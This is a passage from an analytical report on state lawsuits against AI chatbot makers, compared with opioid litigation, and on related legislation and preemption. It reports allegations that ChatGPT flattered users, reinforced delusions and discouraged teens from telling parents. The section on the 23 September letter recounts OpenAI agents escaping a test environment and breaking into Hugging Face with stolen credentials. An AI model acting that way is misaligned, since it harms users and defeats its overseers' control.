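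Coleman pleads unfairness as well as deception, so the state could win even if a court decided that the safety statements were only aspirations. He says consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. The statute allows up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 Kentucky children using the service, it could award at most $20 million.

The second claim uses the same statute but concerns data. Character.AI allegedly collected names, ages, emotional confessions and health information from children under 13 without their parents' permission, then used the conversations to improve its AI model and earn money. Coleman would not have to prove that a conversation damaged a child's health, because the alleged violation is the data collection. That could make this claim easier to win, but the claim has little to do with the harms that prompted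 the comparison with opioids.

Coleman bases his third claim on a state data protection law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before he sued. The law treats information from known children under 13 as sensitive and requires companies to get parental consent. Coleman asks the court to declare that the company would break the law by continuing its conduct, and to forbid it from continuing. The complaint describes the law's start date as in the future, so his office probably drafted this part in 2025.

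The fourth claim draws on other privacy rules, including duties that Kentucky places on cloud service providers and privacy rights under the state constitution. It covers much of the same conduct as the previous two claims, so the state has a fallback if a court finds one of the laws does not apply.

Finally, Coleman accuses the company of unjust enrichment, meaning it made money that would be unfair for it to keep. He wants it to give up what it earned from children's data and from its $9.99-a-month subscriptions. A court would base this award on the company's gains, so the state would not need to calculate a dollar value for anyone's suffering.

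Kentucky's claims do not include public nuisance. Coleman calls Character.AI "defective and unreasonably dangerous", but he does not ask for abatement. Kentucky's account of the harm therefore closely resembles the one about Purdue, but the state seeks a narrower kind of monetary relief.

The Kentucky suit's tactics more closely resemble those of the opioid cases. Coleman relies only on state law and expressly disclaims any federal claim to keep the case in Kentucky's courts. Most states also brought their opioid suits in their own courts. Lawyers from a private firm, Motley Rice, signed the complaint alongside his staff, much as private lawyers represented the counties and cities that sued opioid companies.

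In the complaint, Coleman also responds to an expected defence under Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Opioid makers had no comparable shield. Coleman argues that Character.AI's own system writes the chatbot's replies, so the company cannot treat them as somebody else's speech.

Bloomberg Government described Kentucky's complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws on consumer protection, privacy and children's online services. Later suits have used several of its ideas, although most are against a much larger company.

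### Florida's lawsuit and the Pennsylvania complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and Uthmeier brought broader claims than Coleman had. His ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). They also include strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a dangerous product even if it was not careless. He is asking for damages, the return of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

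Florida mainly accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of putting speed and profit ahead of safety, despite repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The state alleges that they released a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe. Florida's lawsuit resembles the opioid complaints more closely than the other AI lawsuits do, because it combines a public nuisance claim with allegations of internal warnings, false assurances and addiction.

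Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The campaign against Purdue similarly targeted individual executives and the Sackler family. Naming a founder or chief executive as a defendant adds pressure to settle and may give the state another source of money. But the state must then show what that person did or knew, which is harder than showing what a large company knew as a whole.

According to EPIC, the orders Florida wants include a ban on misleading claims that ChatGPT is safe and limits on collecting children's data without parental consent. The state also wants the court to find that OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida are a public nuisance. That finding could lead to an abatement award, though Florida would then have to show what needs repairing and what the repair would cost.

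Pennsylvania's complaint, marked as accepted on 1 May 2026, concerns Character.AI, although Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a blog post that tracks AI litigation, links to it in a list of state lawsuits against OpenAI. The complaint also seems to come from Pennsylvania's Department of State, since the governor's website hosts it under that department's initials. It shows that other state agencies can pursue AI companies too, but it should not count as an attorney general's lawsuit or as one against OpenAI. Pennsylvania's attorney general did sign the August letter that Iowa led.

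### The eight lawsuits of 14 October

Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day in October, each in its own courts. The attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia presented the litigation together at the Iowa Capitol, according to *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (Opsahl, 2026). Filing separately lets each state use its own statute and keep its own judge and jury. OpenAI must also defend itself in eight places at once, as opioid companies had to do on a much larger scale.

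The lawsuits make two kinds of allegation, one of which concerns ChatGPT's conversations with users. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The December 2025 letter raised the same concern about sycophancy.

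Arizona more specifically accuses ChatGPT of encouraging teenagers to share personal information while sometimes discouraging them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Chat records could confirm or refute this and show how often it happened, which would matter a great deal in a state that counts each violation separately.

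The states also allege that AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and interfered with other organisations' computer systems. They say this was foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled people about its safety testing. Idaho goes furthest, claiming that OpenAI's conduct has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

The opioid complaints made no such claim. They dealt with deaths and addiction that were already widespread and that statisticians could count. A court can punish a company for misleading statements about its testing without deciding whether civilisation is at risk, so Idaho may not need its most dramatic claim. Including that claim makes the lawsuit harder to compare with those against Purdue.

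In Nebraska's lawsuit over ChatGPT, Attorney General Mike Hilgers relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The first two are general laws of the kind states used against opioid makers. The third covers the design of online services for young people, so Hilgers does not have to fit every complaint about ChatGPT's design into a law about misleading consumers.

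The states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data and restrictions on testing advanced AI models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The testing restrictions would go well beyond most conduct terms in the opioid settlements, which governed how companies promoted, sold and shipped drugs already on the market. These restrictions would affect OpenAI's research before a product is released.

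OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August. The Associated Press noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The states respond that the teen version may be no safer. Whether it is safer matters more for an injunction, which governs future conduct, than for penalties, which can punish past conduct.

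All eight attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, but the wider campaign has support from both parties. Republicans and Democrats backed the 2025 letters, Democrats in New York and California lead the joint investigation, and California filed its own lawsuit in November. Still, the October group is far smaller than the 42 states that sued Meta in 2023, and states are not yet as united against OpenAI as they were against opioid companies by the time of the national settlements.

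### Texas, California and the choice of claims

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice. Like Florida, Texas also accused the company of making an addictive product, though it sued under consumer protection laws.

California's lawsuit focuses instead on how OpenAI tests its models, and Bonta says little about conversations with teenagers in setting out the case. He alleges that the company removed safeguards from experimental models, failed to watch them properly and then told the public that its testing was secure. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public statements and redacted messages.

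Bonta nevertheless relies more directly than any other attorney general on the opioid plaintiffs' main legal tool. He asks for abatement of a public nuisance, arguing that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. Abatement in the opioid cases mostly meant paying to treat harm that had already happened, while in California's case it would mainly mean making OpenAI test its models more safely. Bonta warns in his complaint that the danger will grow as companies use AI models to build the next generation of models.

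States' use of public nuisance law against AI companies has therefore extended beyond the comparison with addiction. California pleads public nuisance over a danger unrelated to addiction, while Kentucky, whose case has the facts that most resemble Tong's picture of harm to children, does not plead it. Of the lawsuits against chatbot makers, only Florida's clearly combines a public nuisance claim with the comparison with addiction.

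These cases are also new. The states' case against Meta took almost three years to reach trial, and the oldest state lawsuit against OpenAI was only six months old in early December 2026. Judges and juries have had little time to test the evidence, and much of what the states say the companies privately knew is still unproven.

### Connecticut's part

Connecticut does not appear to have sued any AI company by early December 2026, although Tong has said existing law would let him. The state is not one of the eight that sued OpenAI in October, and it did not sign the August letter that preceded most of those lawsuits. It is unclear whether it belongs to the 42-state investigation. None of the companies Tong named as next targets after his re-election is known mainly for a chatbot.

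## The case that AI companies are not like opioid makers

When eight states sued OpenAI in October, the company defended ChatGPT without addressing the comparison with opioids. It said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lacked, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. It conceded that no system could be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, "not just one company".

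Nobody at OpenAI appears to have answered Tong's remark directly, but parts of the case against the comparison are in the company's statements and court filings, and others are in articles by Clay Calvert, a free speech scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The argument is roughly that Purdue sold a drug that can make almost anyone dependent, while OpenAI runs a general tool that most people use for ordinary things. On this view, the few users who came to harm were often already in trouble when they started using it.

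### Everyday benefits

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, for purposes such as learning new skills and dealing with complex healthcare systems. In an earlier company study, about three quarters of conversations concerned practical advice, information or writing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Daily Messages Surge Sixfold... Minor-Only Version Launching End of This Month*.

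OpenAI argues in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that keeping teenagers from AI until adulthood would be like asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet or search engines until they turned 18. The same argument wouldn't work for OxyContin, since a teenager who never takes an opioid has usually missed nothing. Even Common Sense Media, one of OpenAI's main critics, has said that ChatGPT works best for learning and creativity.

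OpenAI also says that, over the course of a week, nearly nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users turn to it to study, look something up, practise a skill or get work done. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure includes anyone who did one of these things during the week, whatever else they did. It would include a boy who asked for help with algebra on Monday and talked about suicide on Thursday.

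Attorneys general can reply that opioids had legitimate uses too. Doctors prescribe them for severe pain, and the distributors agreed to pay billions over medicines that were legal to sell. The lawsuits also do not depend on ChatGPT being useless, because a company can break a law against deception while selling a very useful product. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reviewed the eight complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* and found that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, likewise writes that the core allegation is that OpenAI publicly marketed ChatGPT as safe.

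The benefits are real, but they are a poor defence to that charge. They matter much more when a court decides what to order. Johnson & Johnson could agree to leave the opioid business because other companies made painkillers and its own sales had already ended. Shutting down ChatGPT would take a tool away from hundreds of millions of people it has not harmed. The eight states have instead asked for changes to how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

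### Dependence without a drug

When someone takes opioids for long enough, their body adapts to the drug, and stopping causes withdrawal. Chatbots have no such chemical effect. OpenAI also says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

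The states allege a different kind of dependence. They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence while misleading users about the risks of a chatbot that mimics human relationships (Katz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). Sam Altman has given them some support by describing "emotional overreliance" on the technology as a "really common thing" with young people (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). The company's current rules for users under 18 also forbid ChatGPT from encouraging emotional dependence, which suggests the company thinks it could happen.

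An average of 15 minutes a day is weak evidence too, because it could include a small group of heavy users. Suppose 5% of teenage users spent two hours a day on ChatGPT and the other 95% spent nine minutes. The average would still be under 15 minutes, and the lawsuits would be mostly about the 5%. Some such group probably exists, because OpenAI prompts teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of activity within three hours, according to Duffy's CNN report. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, three in ten said they used AI chatbots daily, and 16% said several times a day or almost constantly (Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*). Those answers cover all chatbots and measure how often teenagers use them, not for how long.

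Laura Zimmerman, who directs research on young people and AI at Common Sense Media, raised two further objections in AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). She said even 15 minutes may affect a teenager's development, because ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds. She also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. If it doesn't, the average may leave out teenagers who registered as adults, and they could well be the heavier users.

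Chatbots do not cause physical dependence, which weakens claims such as Florida's and Texas's that ChatGPT is addictive. Doctors can diagnose opioid addiction, and governments count the people who have it, but so-called AI psychosis is not an officially recognized condition. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) suggests that official recognition would help plaintiffs. However, a state does not need to prove addiction if it alleges that a chatbot gave bad medical advice or reinforced delusions.

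### No suspicious orders to report

Governments built much of their case against opioid distributors on the duty to report sales and refuse suspicious orders. No comparable federal system covers chatbot conversations.

OpenAI has made a similar argument in private lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. The company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

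The states' best answer is that OpenAI can see far more of how its product is used than a drug distributor could. A distributor knew how many pills a pharmacy had ordered, but not who would take them. OpenAI's systems process every word of a conversation, and the company already screens for danger. In July it said it would notify parents when it deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats. The eight states also call the harm to teenagers and the public foreseeable.

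Still, a company can detect a danger without having a legal duty to report it. Because of this difference, lawyers suing OpenAI can't use the simplest version of the case against the opioid distributors, which compared shipment records with an existing rule. The difference helps OpenAI less against a comparison with Purdue, because that case was about deception.

### People already in crisis

Many patients had no addiction before a doctor prescribed them an opioid. By contrast, several of the best-known chatbot cases involve people who were already struggling. OpenAI has made this central to its defence in the first such case to draw wide attention.

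Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. OpenAI disputes what caused his death. In a post quoted by LexisNexis, the company said its court filing includes "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". According to Calvert's summary of the filing, ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer questions about self-harm and directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted.

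OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, noting that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The misuse argument is the weakest part of this defence. People in distress don't consult the terms of use, and a company that trains its chatbot to respond to suicidal users plainly expects to have some. The 100 referrals are harder to interpret, because they are evidence both that the safeguards were working and that the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times while the conversations continued.

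OpenAI says, in a statement that Calvert quotes, that conversations raising concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare. But if only one in 10,000 of its 900 million users had such a conversation in a given week, that would still be 90,000 people.

Calvert argues more broadly that many factors influence a suicide, so courts will have to examine causation case by case. That seems right, and it is a serious obstacle for a family suing over one death. Proving that an opioid caused an overdose is usually easier because a laboratory can find the drug in the body. Causation is less of an obstacle for a state seeking penalties for false statements, because the state can argue that OpenAI misled every parent who relied on them. But the eight states have also alleged that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. To prove that, they will need evidence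 of harm across many people.

A user's prior vulnerability helps the states' moral case about as much as it helps OpenAI's. It makes OpenAI less clearly the cause of a death, but a company that knows vulnerable people rely on its product has more reason to be careful about what it promises them.

### A different answer for every user

Every 10-milligram tablet of a drug is supposed to be the same, so researchers can test a sample and learn something about all of them, and a regulator can approve one label for the packet. ChatGPT generates each reply for the person asking, and its reply to the same question may differ the next day. OpenAI therefore cannot test every answer before anyone sees it, which is presumably part of what the company means when it says no system can be perfect.

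Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. The company argued that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Calvert has argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what chatbots write.

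The technology industry already resists the kind of warning that drug makers accept as routine. On 13 November NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York over a law requiring websites to display warnings written by the state. Foster (2026) announced the suit for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York*, using the slogan that government "cannot force websites to speak for the state". An AI company could raise the same objection to a mandatory warning on a chatbot.

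The states answer that ChatGPT's design is the same for every user, even though its replies vary. They allege that OpenAI built it to agree with users and imitate compassion. If so, personal replies make the product more dangerous than a uniform one, because a lonely user and a paranoid user each get the kind of agreement most likely to affect them. Testers can also measure how often a chatbot fails by sending it thousands of messages, much as a factory samples its tablets.

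Even so, this is probably the most important difference. A state can prove what OpenAI told the public the same way it proved what Purdue told doctors. Proving what ChatGPT told the residents of Iowa means examining a huge number of private conversations, most of them harmless. Calvert (2026) does not dismiss the states' chances for that reason, and writes in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that Florida's lawsuit probably offers other plaintiffs a playbook and cannot be ignored, whether it wins or loses.

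### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI can also say that it has behaved better than Purdue, which pleaded guilty to federal crimes twice. Its main evidence is ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026, about two months before the eight states sued. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version limits material on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sex. A study mode guides students through a problem instead of giving them the answer, and parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

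Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested these promises by repeating, after the launch, the tests it had run on ChatGPT in July and early August. It used the same kinds of accounts and more than 4,000 prompts in all. The results, published on 7 October as *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, were mixed, but the institute rated the product "Unacceptable Risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer something safe.

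In the tests, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But it missed more than one in four cases in which testers thought a teenager needed a referral to crisis help. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering any alerts to a parent. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

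OpenAI disputed the findings in Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*. The table sets its replies beside the main failures.

| What the testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| No parental alerts from newly linked accounts | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours |
| Missed crisis referrals | Its own larger data show that under-18 users saw more hotline information during the period |
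| Adult accounts stayed adult after users said they were 13 | Age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some extra protection in the meantime |
| Teenagers could leave study mode during hours their parents had set | This is deliberate, after advice from education experts and teenagers |

The reply about alerts is plausible. The institute received alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system depends on a long history. But those older accounts would also have had time to finish linking, so the result fits both explanations. Repeating the test a few days after linking would help distinguish the two. OpenAI's answer on crisis referrals is less convincing, because an increase in hotline messages does not show how many teenagers needed one and did not get it.

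The institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including makers of products it assesses, though it says it controls its own findings. In Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), published in November, the institute's head, Tom Siegel, still described the parental controls and study mode as easy to bypass.

The teenage version of ChatGPT gives the states new promises to compare with the product's performance. Siegel called the August launch "much more of a marketing announcement" than finished engineering, which is close to an accusation of deception. The accusation against Purdue went further because it concerned what the company knew. The institute's tests measured what ChatGPT did, and only OpenAI's internal records could show whether the company knew in August that its alerts might fail.

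## The case for legislation over lawsuits

OpenAI responded to the eight states in October by asking for industry-wide policies, which was in effect an argument for legislation. A company has an obvious reason to prefer legislation while states are suing it. But many attorneys general, including Tong, also want new laws, and the opioid litigation gives them some reasons to.

Lawsuits usually begin after the harm has happened, and most of the opioid money arrived more than two decades after OxyContin went on sale. A lawsuit also binds only the companies in it. If OpenAI settled with all eight states, a start-up that later launched a chatbot would have no duty to follow the terms, though its lawyers might advise it to.

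Settlements also leave public standards to private bargaining. Attorneys general negotiated the rules on suspicious orders with three distributors, and no legislature voted on them. Patients who later had trouble getting buprenorphine were not part of those talks. Legislators usually hold public hearings, though companies bargain over statutes too. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Common Sense Media worked together on a California ballot initiative to protect chatbot users under 18, which critics saw as a way to avoid stricter rules.

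### Who should write the rules

Supporters of legislation disagree about whether states or Congress should act, and about how strict the rules should be.

Some state officials and advocacy groups want state laws on AI. In November 2025, attorneys general from 35 states, including Connecticut, and the District of Columbia urged Congress not to block such laws, warning of "disastrous consequences" if the technology went unregulated, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). Three advocacy groups, including EPIC, have written a model state bill that would classify chatbots as products and let attorneys general make safety rules for them. If a state passed the bill, OpenAI could hardly keep arguing there that ChatGPT is not a product.

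Others want strong federal rules that states can help enforce. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser asked for "clear, enforceable guardrails" in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*. Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield wants Congress to set "real safety standards without tying the hands of states", as quoted by Nguyen (2026) in *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules for Artificial Intelligence*. On this view, a federal law should set a minimum, and states could require more.

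In its March 2026 framework, the Trump administration asked Congress to replace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, Biometric Update reported. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also favour national standards over a patchwork of state ones, according to Reuters. They have a point about the patchwork, since a company that offers a chatbot nationwide may have to follow many different definitions and deadlines. But a single standard could solve that problem just as well if it were strict.

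### Connecticut's Senate Bill 5

Connecticut's legislature passed Senate Bill 5 on 1 May 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it about a month later. A more comprehensive bill had failed the year before after Lamont, worried that it would hamper innovation, threatened to veto it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The new law combines narrower rules on several subjects. The table covers the three most relevant to Tong's remark or to his February memorandum.

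| Subject | Main duties | Who can sue | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Respond safely to talk of suicide, self-harm or violence; disclose that the chatbot is not human; protect minors | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Automated employment decisions | Tell applicants and employees about the tool, its purpose and the personal data it uses | Attorney general | 1 October 2027 for notices |
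| Social media for under-18s | Check ages; get a parent's consent for personalised feeds; limit those feeds to one hour a day by default | Attorney general and private individuals | 1 January 2028 |

Violating any of these rules counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, so CUTPA's penalties of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation should apply. Until the end of 2027, an employer or software developer that breaks the employment rules may get 60 days to fix the problem first.

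The chatbot rules cover systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user. Character.AI clearly fits that description, and ChatGPT probably does. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, the company must remind them that it is not one, every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The company must also publish its method for detecting users at risk of suicide.

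The law goes further for minors by regulating product design. Before offering a companion chatbot to someone it "knows or has reason to believe" is under 18, a company must prevent the chatbot from engaging in romantic interactions, encouraging disordered eating, or using manipulation to prolong a chat. The manipulation ban covers cutting a child off from family and fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence", a phrase the law does not define. In *Unpacking SB5* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper called these requirements a potential ban on providing chatbots to children. They could have that effect if courts read "prevent" strictly, because no company can promise that its chatbot will never fail.

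The employment rules are less strict. Employers must give notice when software meaningfully alters a decision about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, but they don't have to test the software for bias. They still can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they used software.

A statute can prompt new lawsuits even if it replaces others. The social media rules in Connecticut's law will probably meet the most resistance in court. The law includes a time limit and health warnings, and judges have already blocked a comparable time limit in Virginia and a health warning law in Colorado.

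### California, New York and Colorado

California and New York passed chatbot laws in 2025. Both laws define a companion chatbot as one that simulates a continuing human relationship by asking for personal details and remembering them. Both require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have safety protocols, according to Bloomberg Government. California's law also protects minors and requires audits, so Connecticut's law is closer to California's than to New York's.

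Colorado is best known for a different kind of AI law, a 2024 act meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in areas such as housing, employment and education. By July 2026, the state had repealed the original version and replaced it with one that focuses on disclosure, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Colorado was not among the eight other states that the Future of Privacy Forum listed as writing companion chatbot rules when Connecticut's bill became law.

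### The letter of 23 September

On 23 September 2026, 26 attorneys general, including Tong, asked the leaders of Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems immediately. New York's Letitia James led the group, which represented 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). The group called itself bipartisan, but the article identifies only one Republican, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma.

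The letter dealt mainly with the incident that led California to sue OpenAI. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that an unknown party was attacking its systems. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. Outside researchers later found that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had been working together on more complex projects as early as May. The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal and can teach it to pursue that goal recklessly. They added that AI companies were unlikely to fix the problem quickly enough because of their incentives.

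The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists five demands:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts
- government investigations of AI incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions made by experienced people free of pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
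- no preemption of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce the federal ones

ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the attorneys general also wrote that they were pursuing AI companies under existing state laws, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters". This comes close to conceding that lawsuits modeled on the opioid cases have a limit. Opioid money can pay for treatment, housing and naloxone because the harm built up over years and many of the people affected can still recover. If an AI system escaped a company's control and disabled a power grid, a settlement could pay for repairs but could not bring back anyone who died. KIRO 7's *Wash. AG Nick Brown calls for checks on AI development from Congress* (2026) quotes Brown, Washington's attorney general, warning that inaction would lead to "potentially existential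 risks", and no settlement could compensate for a disaster of that kind.

Fear of a huge judgment might make companies more careful, but damages beyond what they can pay add no further deterrent. States can also ask a judge to intervene before a disaster, as California has, but they must first learn of the danger. In this case, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and called the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. A reporting law would help states learn of such dangers. From 1 January, New York will require AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

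The concession is narrow because the letter was about the most advanced systems and the danger of losing control of them. The signatories did not suggest that lawsuits are the wrong response to a company that misleads parents about a chatbot.

Regulation does not always prevent a disaster either. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, argued that government already regulates everything from aircraft to aspirin to protect the public (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Government regulated opioids too, but the sales reports it required did not stop the oversupply of pills, and a reporting rule is useful only if somebody acts on the reports.

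### Federal preemption in December 2026

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency sometimes can under powers Congress has given it, but a president cannot do so by executive order. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against an effort to block state AI laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). As of early December 2026, no federal statute had preempted those laws. A broadly worded federal law could block both state AI statutes and lawsuits brought under general consumer protection law.

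#### Executive action

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a single federal approach to AI. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but its plans for national legislation made an exception for child safety laws, according to Inside Investigator. Tong called the lack of federal rules an "inexcusable federal vacuum", the Hartford Business Journal reported. The order does not bar states from using their consumer protection statutes, and most of the lawsuits against AI companies were filed after it was signed.

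The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The FTC published a proposal in July 2026 based on the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Arnold & Porter (2026) explained that, under the FTC's theory, a company deceives its users if it secretly steers a model towards an ideological aim instead of what they asked for. The FTC concluded that a state law such as Colorado's original act was "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with federal regulation. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, replied in its comments on the proposal that the agency cannot displace state laws that Congress has left alone.

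An ordinary claim that OpenAI lied about its safety testing should survive this proposal, because OpenAI can tell the truth about testing without changing what ChatGPT writes. A court order that dictated ChatGPT's answers would be easier to challenge. Under CUTPA, Connecticut courts are to be guided by the FTC's interpretations of the federal ban, so a final policy statement might influence a case there even if it preempted no state law.

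#### Federal suits

The Justice Department has backed xAI in two cases against state AI laws. xAI sued over Colorado's act in April 2026, and the department moved to join the suit later that month, its first intervention in such a case, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, partly because it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Three days later, a judge paused enforcement, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. The state then repealed the act before it took effect.

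In August the department also filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Both cases challenge specific AI statutes, so a win for xAI would not strike down a general law like CUTPA. But depending on the court's reasoning, a win in Minnesota could give xAI arguments against Virginia and Oregon, which are suing over similar images.

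#### Bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Capitol Releases shows that the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which has narrower preemption. They introduced the new bill on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

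The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent organisations to assess their safety measures. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general who opted in could seek up to $1 million per day for each violation of the Act's transparency and assessment rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That daily maximum would be 200 times what CUTPA allows for a wilful violation.

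In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws and laws protecting minors. A suit accusing OpenAI of deceiving the public could therefore go ahead, and a suit under Connecticut's chatbot rules for children probably could too. California might have more trouble with a court order requiring OpenAI to undergo audits, because the company could argue that this was a new duty the bill forbids.

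The bill's summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The September letter cited AI laws in the same three states as worth keeping. Attorneys general who want strong federal rules may therefore have to decide whether the new powers are worth losing those laws.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Its effect on consumer protection claims would depend on how it defined "state AI law". If the term meant only statutes written for AI, the bill would not override CUTPA. A broader definition could also cover general laws like CUTPA whenever a state used them against an AI company.

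### How lawsuits and statutes help each other

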